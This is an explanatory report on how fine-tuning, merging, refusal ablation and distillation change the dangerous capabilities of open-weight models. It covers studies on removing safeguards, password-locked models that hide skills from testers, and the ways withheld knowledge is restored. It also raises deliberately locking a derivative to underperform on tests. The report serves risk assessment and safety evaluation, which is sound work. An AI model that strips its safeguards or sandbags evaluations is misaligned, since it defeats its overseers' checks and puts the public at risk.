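# Detecting dangerous capability gains in fine-tuned and merged open-weight models

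## What is a derivative model, and when has it crossed a danger threshold?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Researchers can study these models without a company's permission, and businesses adapt them to their own work. A derivative is a model made from one or more released models, which are its parents. Most derivatives have ordinary uses, such as a translation tool or a copy small enough for a laptop. The worry is that one could give someone serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack when its parent would have refused or been unable to help, and that nobody would notice.

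Detecting dangerous capabilities matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, which a company runs on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A host can stop offering a model file, but existing copies keep circulating, and anyone running one can switch off its filters.

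### What weights are and how people change them

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by large tables of weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the most popular open models of 2026, has about 28 billion weights. Hardly any of them mean anything alone, so nobody can tell by reading them whether the model has expertise in virology.

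Full fine-tuning continues the parent model's training. The fine-tuner supplies examples or rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the desired output more likely. This produces a new weight file as large as the parent's. Subtracting the parent's weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, which contains everything the extra training changed.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter gets a similar effect from a much smaller file. Training leaves the parent's weights unchanged and produces only a correction to them. For a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, almost 16.8 million numbers, the correction is the product of two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model computes with W + BA. The adapter stores 131,072 numbers for that table, less than 1% of the original. The adapter only works with its parent, so a tester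 has to find the right parent and load the two together.

Merging usually needs no training at all. Someone takes several models of the same design, most often siblings from one parent, and combines their weights by a formula. The simplest is an average. Another common one adds up weight differences:

new weights = parent + λ₁ × (model 1 − parent) + λ₂ × (model 2 − parent)

The λs set how strongly each model counts. There is no new training data, and so no dataset for a suspicious outsider to inspect.

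Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A derivative whose weights come from an ordinary open model can therefore gain skills from a closed model, whose weights are not public. In direct weight editing, a person identifies which part of the weights produces a behaviour and alters that part by calculation. Its best-known use is to remove a model's tendency to refuse.

Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, much like rounding prices to the nearest pound. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks Qwen3.8-27B from about 56 gigabytes to about 14. This tends to reduce the model's ability slightly. Quantisation matters for safety mostly because a model that needed a server may then run on a good home computer.

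People freely combine these methods. In late October 2026, the front page of Hugging Face's *Models* directory, the main public catalogue of open models, listed a derivative with about 1.7 million downloads. According to its name, the model was based on Qwen3.8-27B, had its refusals removed, leaned towards coding and came in a compressed format.

### Ability and willingness

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a test about dangerous subjects can mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge and declines to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of the second in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, their study of how dangerous other people could make OpenAI's gpt-oss. The release candidate scored zero on one set of written-answer biology questions because it refused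 to answer them.

Two terms keep these apart. Underlying capability is what a model can do when it does not refuse and when someone prompts and equips it well. Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that it answers. ("Willingness" is a handy word for compliance and implies nothing about a model's inner life.) Multiplying the two gives a rough proxy for the help a user can actually obtain:

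effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazard-related questions × compliance

Suppose a parent model would answer 60% of dangerous requests correctly if it never refused, but it complies with only 5% of them. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. If someone removes the refusals, compliance rises to 95% and the figure to 0.57, though the model has learned nothing. If someone instead keeps the refusals and trains the parent on advanced biology until its accuracy reaches 80%, the figure rises to only 0.04. This second derivative is arguably more worrying, because the next person to download it can remove the refusals and raise the figure to 0.76. The product describes only the model's current state. Because compliance is easy to change when weights are open, testers need to see accuracy and compliance separately.

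The proxy has other weaknesses. Accuracy has to be measured only on questions the model attempted, or refusals count twice. Blind guessing scores 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions, so a model that knows nothing and never refuses would score 0.25. The formula also treats exam answers as if they were help, which is a large assumption.

### Three ways to become more dangerous

A modification can bring a model closer to a danger threshold by removing refusals, bringing out ability the model already had, or adding new ability, and each of these changes calls for a different test.

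Lost refusals are the easiest change to detect. A tester gives the parent and derivative models the same dangerous requests and counts how many each one answers. This doesn't require a biologist, but the count doesn't measure how good the answers are.

Bringing out existing ability is subtler, because a model may have relevant knowledge but use it badly, for example by giving up early or searching the web clumsily. Wallace and colleagues put much of their effort into training gpt-oss to browse better, since OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. To recognise this kind of gain, a tester has to give the parent the same advantages as the derivative: the same tools, careful prompting, several attempts and no refusals. If the parent then matches the derivative, the derivative has mainly made an existing ability easier to reach. That still matters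 to an unskilled user, who might never have managed the prompting alone.

Added ability takes the most work to establish because the tester needs tasks at which even a well-equipped parent fails, questions that were not in the derivative's training data, and often graders who know the field. The fine-tuner's intentions are a poor guide to what to test for. Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous skill can be a by-product of training for general science or ordinary security work.

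These effects occur together in real cases. When the same team trained gpt-oss for biology, the model's scores rose partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. The line between bringing out an ability and adding one is also unclear, because a tester can show only that the parent model failed at the level of effort tried, and more effort might have succeeded.

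### One threshold: OpenAI's "High" level in biology

Calling a derivative dangerous requires a threshold, and the large developers have set their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, defines a level called High. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

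The wording is narrower than it looks. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the person would have had anyway, which OpenAI defines as unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which rules out most of the population. "Known" excludes new threats. A model reaches a higher level, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

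Because the baseline is 2021, the existence of other dangerous models does not change the threshold. If ten free models already gave such help, an eleventh would still be High. A derivative can therefore cross the threshold while adding almost nothing to what is already available. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what other available models already offered. They gave that comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases, reasoning that the company can do little once the weights are out.

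The definition of High concerns what a person manages to do in the world, whereas a benchmark measures what a model produces on a set of tasks, so no benchmark score defines High. An older OpenAI experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, illustrates this gap. Participants with a language model gave more accurate answers than those with only the internet, by 0.88 points out of ten among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even if they had been, the researchers could not have said what the differences meant for safety. They called for more work on which scores indicate a meaningful rise in risk, and noted that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

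OpenAI uses scores as warnings. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and the quality of the tests. The committee can ask for deeper work, such as expert probing or laboratory studies, before it makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical evaluations. Low scores are often more informative than high ones. Wallace and colleagues treat poor results on cybersecurity tests as a strong sign that a model lacks necessary skills, but they do not take good results as proof that it has reached the High capability level.

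Even a model's own developer can need several rounds of evaluation to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI thought that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, that it had. OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, so the definition of High given above is from the April 2025 version.

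### From three million models to a judgement

Detection takes four steps. First, something prompts a look, such as a complaint, a suggestive name or a sudden burst of downloads. A quick screen then picks a few models out of many. A more thorough test measures what those few can do, and finally someone judges whether the results show that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

Inside a company like OpenAI, someone is responsible for each step. The framework also covers the company's own derivatives. A model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from a parent below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. That rule is sensible for people who know what they trained on, but when a stranger uploads a derivative, there may be no one who knows enough to have such a reason. A miss at the screening step is also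 worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary test, while a miss usually means that nobody tests the model.

A screen is needed because there are too many models to test them all. Hugging Face's counter showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the platform's summer report, the total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or about 2,500 models a day. Constellation Research quotes figures from the same Hugging Face report showing that the Qwen family alone gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day over those months. By the end of November, the family had passed 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

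A one-hour automated check of every model is just about conceivable. If every model fitted on one machine, about a hundred machines running day and night could keep up with the 2,500 new models a day, though one machine would need about 364 years to check the existing ones. Nobody will pay to test every new model thoroughly. To find the worst that gpt-oss could become, Wallace and colleagues simulated an adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

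The raw count exaggerates the task, because many of the files generate images or speech and many others are repackaged copies of the same model. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. A platform could start with those most-downloaded repositories, which numbered about 44,000 at the summer count. But popularity is a weak indicator of danger, since a single download by the wrong person may be enough. The count also excludes derivatives that their makers never upload.

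## Does removing a model's refusals make it more capable?

Removing a model's refusals usually changes its knowledge little but makes it far more likely to provide that knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran one of the broadest tests of this. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, they compared eleven open-weight models with copies whose safeguards they had removed. Six were from Meta's Llama-3 family, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The "safety gap" is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the two versions of a model.

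### Eleven models, before and after

To measure accuracy, the researchers used WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge that could also help an attacker. To keep refusals from affecting the score, the researchers measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with A, B, C or D and counted the most likely letter as its choice, even if the model would have refused in a written reply.

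Measuring compliance required openly dangerous requests. Another language model wrote 1,111 of them, including 283 about biological weapons, and an automatic judge decided whether each reply complied or refused.

The team removed safeguards in two ways. The first was fine-tuning, either on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or on sets of 50 and 1,000 examples with only safe answers. The safe sets simulated fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident. The second was refusal ablation, which hobbyists call "abliteration" and which needs no training. As a model reads a request, each layer passes on a long list of numbers. One pattern in those numbers, called a direction, tends to appear when the model is going to refuse. Refusal ablation edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern.

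Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from a little over 55% for the smallest Llama to 85% for the largest. Refusal ablation changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point in any Llama model, and fine-tuning by no more than three. Compliance changed much more. Most of the original Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, but after ablation the larger ones answered nearly all of them.

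Effective dangerous capability is accuracy multiplied by compliance, so a large rise in compliance can increase it sharply even if accuracy doesn't change. With accuracy steady at 0.80, raising compliance from 0.04 to 0.95 raises effective dangerous capability from 0.032 to 0.76. The measured biology figures follow the same pattern. The "after" figures below are for refusal ablation, except for Llama-3.1-405B, which the team could only fine-tune.

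| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Product, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.67 | 0.01 → 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.03 → 0.85 | 0.02 → 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.00 → 0.98 | 0.00 → 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.99 | 0.15 → 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (fine-tuned) | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 |
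| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.32 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.98 | 0.18 → 0.82 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. That is broadly right, but the reasons differ between model families. The small Qwen models had few refusals to remove, since Qwen2.5-1.5B already complied with three quarters of the biology requests. The gap is wider in the larger Qwen models mainly because their originals refuse more. Among the Llama models, ablation removed refusals less completely from the smallest, which accounts for part of the gap's growth up to 8 billion weights. The gap is slightly smaller at 70 billion than at 8 billion because the 70-billion original refused less reliably. Accuracy, however, rises steadily with size, so a larger uncensored copy could give someone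 more correct information.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals unintentionally. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, Llama-3.1-8B went from answering almost none of the biology requests to answering 86% of them. A derivative that loses its refusals this way may not have "uncensored" in its name.

Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the models' answers. Each model answered 100 harmless trivia questions, and another AI model graded the written answers. Fine-tuned copies typically scored 10 to 30 points below their originals, though the biggest models lost less. After training on the harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 93% to 70%, while the 405-billion-parameter model fell only from 97% to 92%. Ablated Llama models stayed within two points of their originals, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions.

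### Uncensored models that people actually download

The hobbyists whose models people download may remove safeguards more or less carefully than laboratory researchers do. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study in *Future Internet*, tested 20 modified models from Hugging Face and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts, on topics such as fraud, disinformation and criminal instructions. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion.

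The study also argues that the modified models lost little ability, but its evidence is weak. Only 0.6% of their replies were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, which shows that the models could still write, but the study didn't test whether the replies were correct.

Better evidence comes from *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026). Young made 42 uncensored derivatives of ten open models, including the recent Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and tested them on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding and instruction following. Each derivative's average score was between 4.2 points lower and 0.9 points higher than its parent's. Young treats differences of one or two points on a benchmark as noise.

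Young also tested eight uncensored models that other people had published. The ones that refused least had lost almost no capability. One uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of 972 harmful requests, compared with 89.9% for the original, and its average benchmark score was within a point of the original's. Someone who downloads a well-made uncensored model therefore gets roughly the full ability of the original.

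Results on general knowledge are similar. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for six models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Refusal ablation changed each model's score by at most 2.1 points. The largest change was a drop in Qwen3-32B's score, which stayed almost the same when a random direction was removed instead.

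Maths ability is more easily damaged. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found that scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, changed by between +1.5 and −18.8 points depending on the tool and the model. Young attributes this to the problems taking several steps, so that disrupting one step spoils the answer. The 2026 study found a larger loss from a variant designed for Gemma's architecture, which cut refusals further but lowered Gemma-4-31B's average score by 21.4 points and its score on a coding test by 53 points.

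Removing refusals can also shift a model's predictions and confidence. When *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) gave original and edited models identical evidence about markets, the edited models predicted a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often. They were no better at forecasting, and neither version did better than chance. The edit also made one model family more confident and another less. The side effects in these studies are mostly losses of skill or shifts like these, and none is a convincing gain in ability.

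### From exam answers to practical help

Most of this evidence comes from exams, which are a weak guide to whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. Llama-3.2-1B answers 57% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Hardly anyone would trust a model that small to guide laboratory work, yet its ablated copy gets an effective dangerous capability of 0.38. Multiple-choice tests can also miss changes in what a model can do. In the trivia results, fine-tuning lowered some Llama models' scores on written answers by more than 20 points but left their multiple-choice scores unchanged. Such tests can presumably miss a gain of the same kind.

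Accuracy on harmless questions may also overstate accuracy on dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their formula, which multiplies scores from two different sets of questions. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives some reason for concern. It defines the "tax" as the share of a model's normal accuracy lost when a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model into answering, gets round its refusals. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly normally and 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. Young cites the paper as finding losses of up to 92%. However, jailbreaks distort the request as well as the reply, and the benchmark results above suggest that a good weight edit reduces accuracy much less.

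Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical test in *Willing but Unable*. They wanted flawed code for training security scanners, so they asked three Qwen2.5-Coder models to rewrite 70 safe programs to include a weakness that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. Automatic scanners checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the scanners flagged.

The 14-billion-parameter model refused every request, which made it look incapable. After refusal ablation, it succeeded on 88% of one set of programs and 97% of the other. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 90% on both. The 3-billion-parameter model reached only 25% and 48%, slightly less than before ablation, when it had hardly refused at all. It failed because it couldn't do the task, and would copy the safe code and add a comment, or change the wrong part.

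The middle model is the most informative. Before the edit, it refused 73% of requests for the longer programs but succeeded on about 81% of those it accepted. After the edit, it accepted every request and succeeded on 90%. The gain seems to come mainly from attempting requests it used to refuse, rather than from being better at the task. The test covered one fairly easy kind of coding task and one model family, so it is weak evidence about biology. But it is better evidence than another exam, because the model produced working code that people could check.

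*Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared removing refusals with training, using very small models (at most 3 billion parameters) and defensive security tasks such as repairing vulnerable code. Removing the refusal direction raised the average score only from 0.46 to 0.50, but raised compliance with unsafe requests outside those tasks from 0.10 to 0.47. Training a LoRA adapter on security tasks raised the score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. A tester who checked only for lost refusals would have flagged the model with the refusal direction removed and missed the trained one, which had become much better at the tasks.

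None of these studies tested a model on long jobs that require tools, and Young's 2026 benchmarks ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Removing refusals could raise or lower a model's score on long jobs. If a job takes 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13%. An edit that slightly damages a model could therefore make it a much worse agent. But refusals also interrupt jobs. A parent model that makes no errors but refuses at one step in 50 would finish only 13% of the jobs, and removing its refusals would raise that to 100% without adding any skill. A jump in an agent score is therefore poor evidence of new skill unless the tester has also run the parent without refusals.

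### Which version of the parent did the developer judge?

Even if removing refusals adds no ability, an uncensored model could cross a danger threshold that its parent stayed below, depending on how the developer tested the parent.

Suppose the developer tests the parent model with its refusals intact, using questions that call for written answers. The parent refuses nearly all of them and scores close to zero, so the developer reports that it is below the threshold. Someone then publishes an uncensored copy that answers the same questions well enough to be above the threshold. The copy has exactly the same knowledge as the parent, but the developer's test measured the parent's refusals instead of that knowledge.

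Testing a model with its refusals in place is reasonable for a closed model, as long as the company keeps the safeguards working. OpenAI's High level concerns help to novices, and a novice who gets a refusal hasn't received help. This is a bad argument for an open model, because someone else can remove the refusals once and share the result with novices who don't know how. Hugging Face already hosted thousands of repositories of these uncensored models by September 2025. If an uncensored copy of an open model reaches the High threshold, it makes more sense to say that the parent crossed it on the day of its release and that the copy made this visible.

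If the developer removed the model's refusals before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and the model still stayed below the threshold, an uncensored copy is close to something the developer has already tested. Losing its refusals is not enough reason to think the copy has crossed the threshold. But if the developer prompted the model badly or gave it poor tools during testing, the parent model may have been above the threshold all along.

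It is often unclear from public reports which case applies. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested their models with safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither methods nor results. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for its models. The kind of test also matters. A low score on WMDP, which is scored by the answer letter the model rates most likely, would mean much the same with refusals on or off, while a low score on written answers or agent tasks could be due entirely to refusals.

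A model labeled "uncensored" may have been changed in ways beyond removing its refusals. Several of the most compliant models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had undergone both refusal ablation and further fine-tuning, and the most compliant of all was a merge. For such a model, even good tests of the parent with its refusals removed account only for the missing refusals, not for anything else the extra training or merging added.

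## When does fine-tuning add dangerous ability?

Adding dangerous ability through fine-tuning takes the least computing when the parent model already has the skill, or when it lacks only material that its developer kept out of the training data. A single training example is sometimes enough if the skill is already there, and restoring ability lost to missing material has cost less than $100 in small models. The largest gain took far more computing and came when the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its open-weight model Kimi K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro. The score on a hacking test rose from 33% to 81%, although Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from the new training data.

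### Skills that a model has but doesn't show

To measure how much training brings out a hidden skill, researchers need a model that certainly has one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training open models with about 7 billion weights to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password. Without the password, each model imitated the answers of a weaker model, so a locked coding model looked about as good as one with 1 billion weights. The team then tried to recover the skill by fine-tuning, without using the password.

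On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a page of code. Training on one locked skill also brought back others, including some locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, often worked too when the researchers had no good answers to train on but could tell good attempts from bad ones.

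These are large gains from very little data, and they involve no new knowledge. The amount of training is therefore a better clue to where a gain came from than the size of the gain. One example can't teach a model to program, so if one example makes its code much better, the model could already program. But a longer training run doesn't prove that an ability is new, because the multiple-choice models needed hundreds of examples to recover knowledge they already had.

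An artificial lock may be easier to undo than an ordinary failure to use a skill. Greenblatt and colleagues partly addressed this by locking some models from the start of their training, with broadly similar results. The quality of the examples is a more serious limit, because poor demonstrations left the models below their full ability however many the researchers used. Few testers can write good answers to questions at the forefront of virology research, and a tester who fails to bring out a skill hasn't shown that the model lacks it. Someone could also deliberately lock a derivative before uploading it, so that it would do badly on any test that relied on prompting alone.

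### Knowledge that the developer withheld

Some developers try to release models that lack dangerous knowledge. One method is unlearning, which is extra training that suppresses a finished model's knowledge of a subject. It has a poor record. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can consistently undo existing protections of this kind within several hundred fine-tuning steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples). Protections that can be undone so quickly probably only hide the knowledge, much as a password lock does.

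Developers can instead filter the data before training, so that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which was about 8% of the documents. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on questions about biological threats but matched a model trained on unfiltered data on everything else. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as protections added after training withstood.

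Those 300 million tokens are equal to only about 0.05% of the model's original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run takes about ten hours on an Nvidia H200 chip and costs around $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model, which many people would find harder than paying for the run.

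The ability that could be restored was also small. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model when it reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions. Fully restoring the missing knowledge would bring a filtered model to about that level, which is below the 57% that Dombrowski and colleagues measured for Llama-3.2-1B. The experiment is good evidence of how long a lack of knowledge lasts under attack, but not of what someone would gain by restoring the knowledge to a large modern model, since the unfiltered version might have much more of it.

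The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had fetched it. O'Brien and colleagues tried several combinations of protections, and none stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieved documents. Testing a derivative without search could therefore miss much of what it can do.

The advantage of filtering over unlearning varies a lot between studies. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in and measured how many tokens of it a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as an unlearned model. A model trained without whole medical documents, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*,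 needed only 1.5 times as many. The two studies differ in their unlearning methods, model sizes and measures, so the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found may not carry over to other models.

Newer methods try to make the missing knowledge harder to put back. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and alternated ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. Their 1-billion-weight model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack on *Deep Ignorance*, the attack would cost about $1,000, which a determined hobbyist could still afford. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines the unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training and then removes those weights. The resulting model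 resisted fine-tuning for about as long as a strictly filtered one.

All of these results come from small models and harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, but they point to an important difference between uncensored models and derivatives trained on new material. If a developer removes a parent model's refusals and tests it properly, the result is a fair guide to what an uncensored copy can do. A parent whose training data was filtered, however, can score low on the same test because it doesn't know the subject, and a derivative trained on the missing material can then be more capable than anything the developer tested.

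### Models trained on proteins instead of text

Biological foundation models learn from protein or DNA sequences as language models learn from text. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

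Maiwald and colleagues tested this precaution by training their own versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the data and others on the same data with viral proteins removed. In the largest model, the filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Predictions for other proteins barely changed. The larger the model, the more the filtering worsened its predictions for viral proteins.

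Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences then restored average performance to the level of an unfiltered model of the same size. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one H100 chip, or about $79. The data is also easier to find than it would be for a language model, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

Restoring the model with 3 billion weights took roughly three to six times as much computing as restoring the one with 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the computing needed could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But Rathi and Radford found that bigger language models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover. Neither study included a model anywhere near the size of today's leading ones.

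In the protein experiments, a filtered model also gained ability without seeing any of the withheld data. Fine-tuning it only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins improved its predictions for viral proteins enough to close 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. A biologist with no interest in viruses could still accidentally undo part of the effect of a developer's filtering.

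The tests measured predictions about viral proteins, so they don't show that a restored model would help anyone make a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk. ESM-2 models are also relatively weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, so restoring one mostly recreates an unremarkable ability. The evidence for Evo 2 is harder to interpret because no unfiltered version exists for comparison. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues (2025) had earlier improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that its developers had excluded, but nobody can say how much of the lost ability came back.

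### Ability borrowed from a stronger model

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs can also add new ability. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training open models on harmless-looking outputs from a safeguarded model closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry ability between the open models and an unrestricted frontier model.

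The 40% is a share of the gap between two scores, so it doesn't mean the models succeeded at 40% of the tasks. If an open model scored 2 points and the frontier model 7, recovering 40% of the gap would bring the open model to 4. The scores came from judgements of written answers, and nobody tried the chemistry in a laboratory. Even so, this kind of gain is more worrying than the return of withheld textbook knowledge. The tasks themselves were hazardous, and because the models had lost their refusals before the training began, greater compliance can't explain the improvement. Anyone inspecting the training data for dangerous content would also have found little to object to.

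### Hacking skill as a by-product

Many people fine-tune models for legitimate security work, but much of the skill a model needs to repair software could also help it attack software, because both jobs start with finding the flaw. David and Gervais showed that a LoRA adapter can specialise a small model in security work with little compute. Their tasks were defensive, so their results don't show how much attacking skill such training also adds.

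Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model, provides more direct evidence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more computing spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) summarises Moonshot's disclosure that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before releasing the model, it removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

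Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for the parent and for K3.1 Pro with and without the removal:

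| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the parent | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Removing the material that Moonshot had identified as security-related doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had added 57.2 percentage points to the parent's success rate, and 47.7 of them, about five sixths, remained. Some of the full gain was hardly a by-product, since the original training included security tasks. The remaining gain is much better evidence of a by-product, because it didn't depend on the removed material.

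Two other explanations could account for some of what remained. Moonshot's filter may have missed relevant data, because ordinary programming material often discusses bugs. K3.1 Pro may also have become better at long jobs in general, such as running a program, reading the error and trying again. In that case, part of the gain came from making better use of information about software flaws that K3 already contained. A tester could check this by giving K3 more attempts and better tools and measuring how far its score rose. The distinction would matter little to someone planning an attack, because the released model solves most of the tasks either way.

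Casper and colleagues identified this problem before Moonshot's release. They concluded that filtering works best when a developer can remove a whole field of science or engineering, and they listed hacking as an open question because attack and defence are closely intertwined. A developer can still sell a good coding assistant after leaving out virology, but not after leaving out everything that helps a model understand how programs fail.

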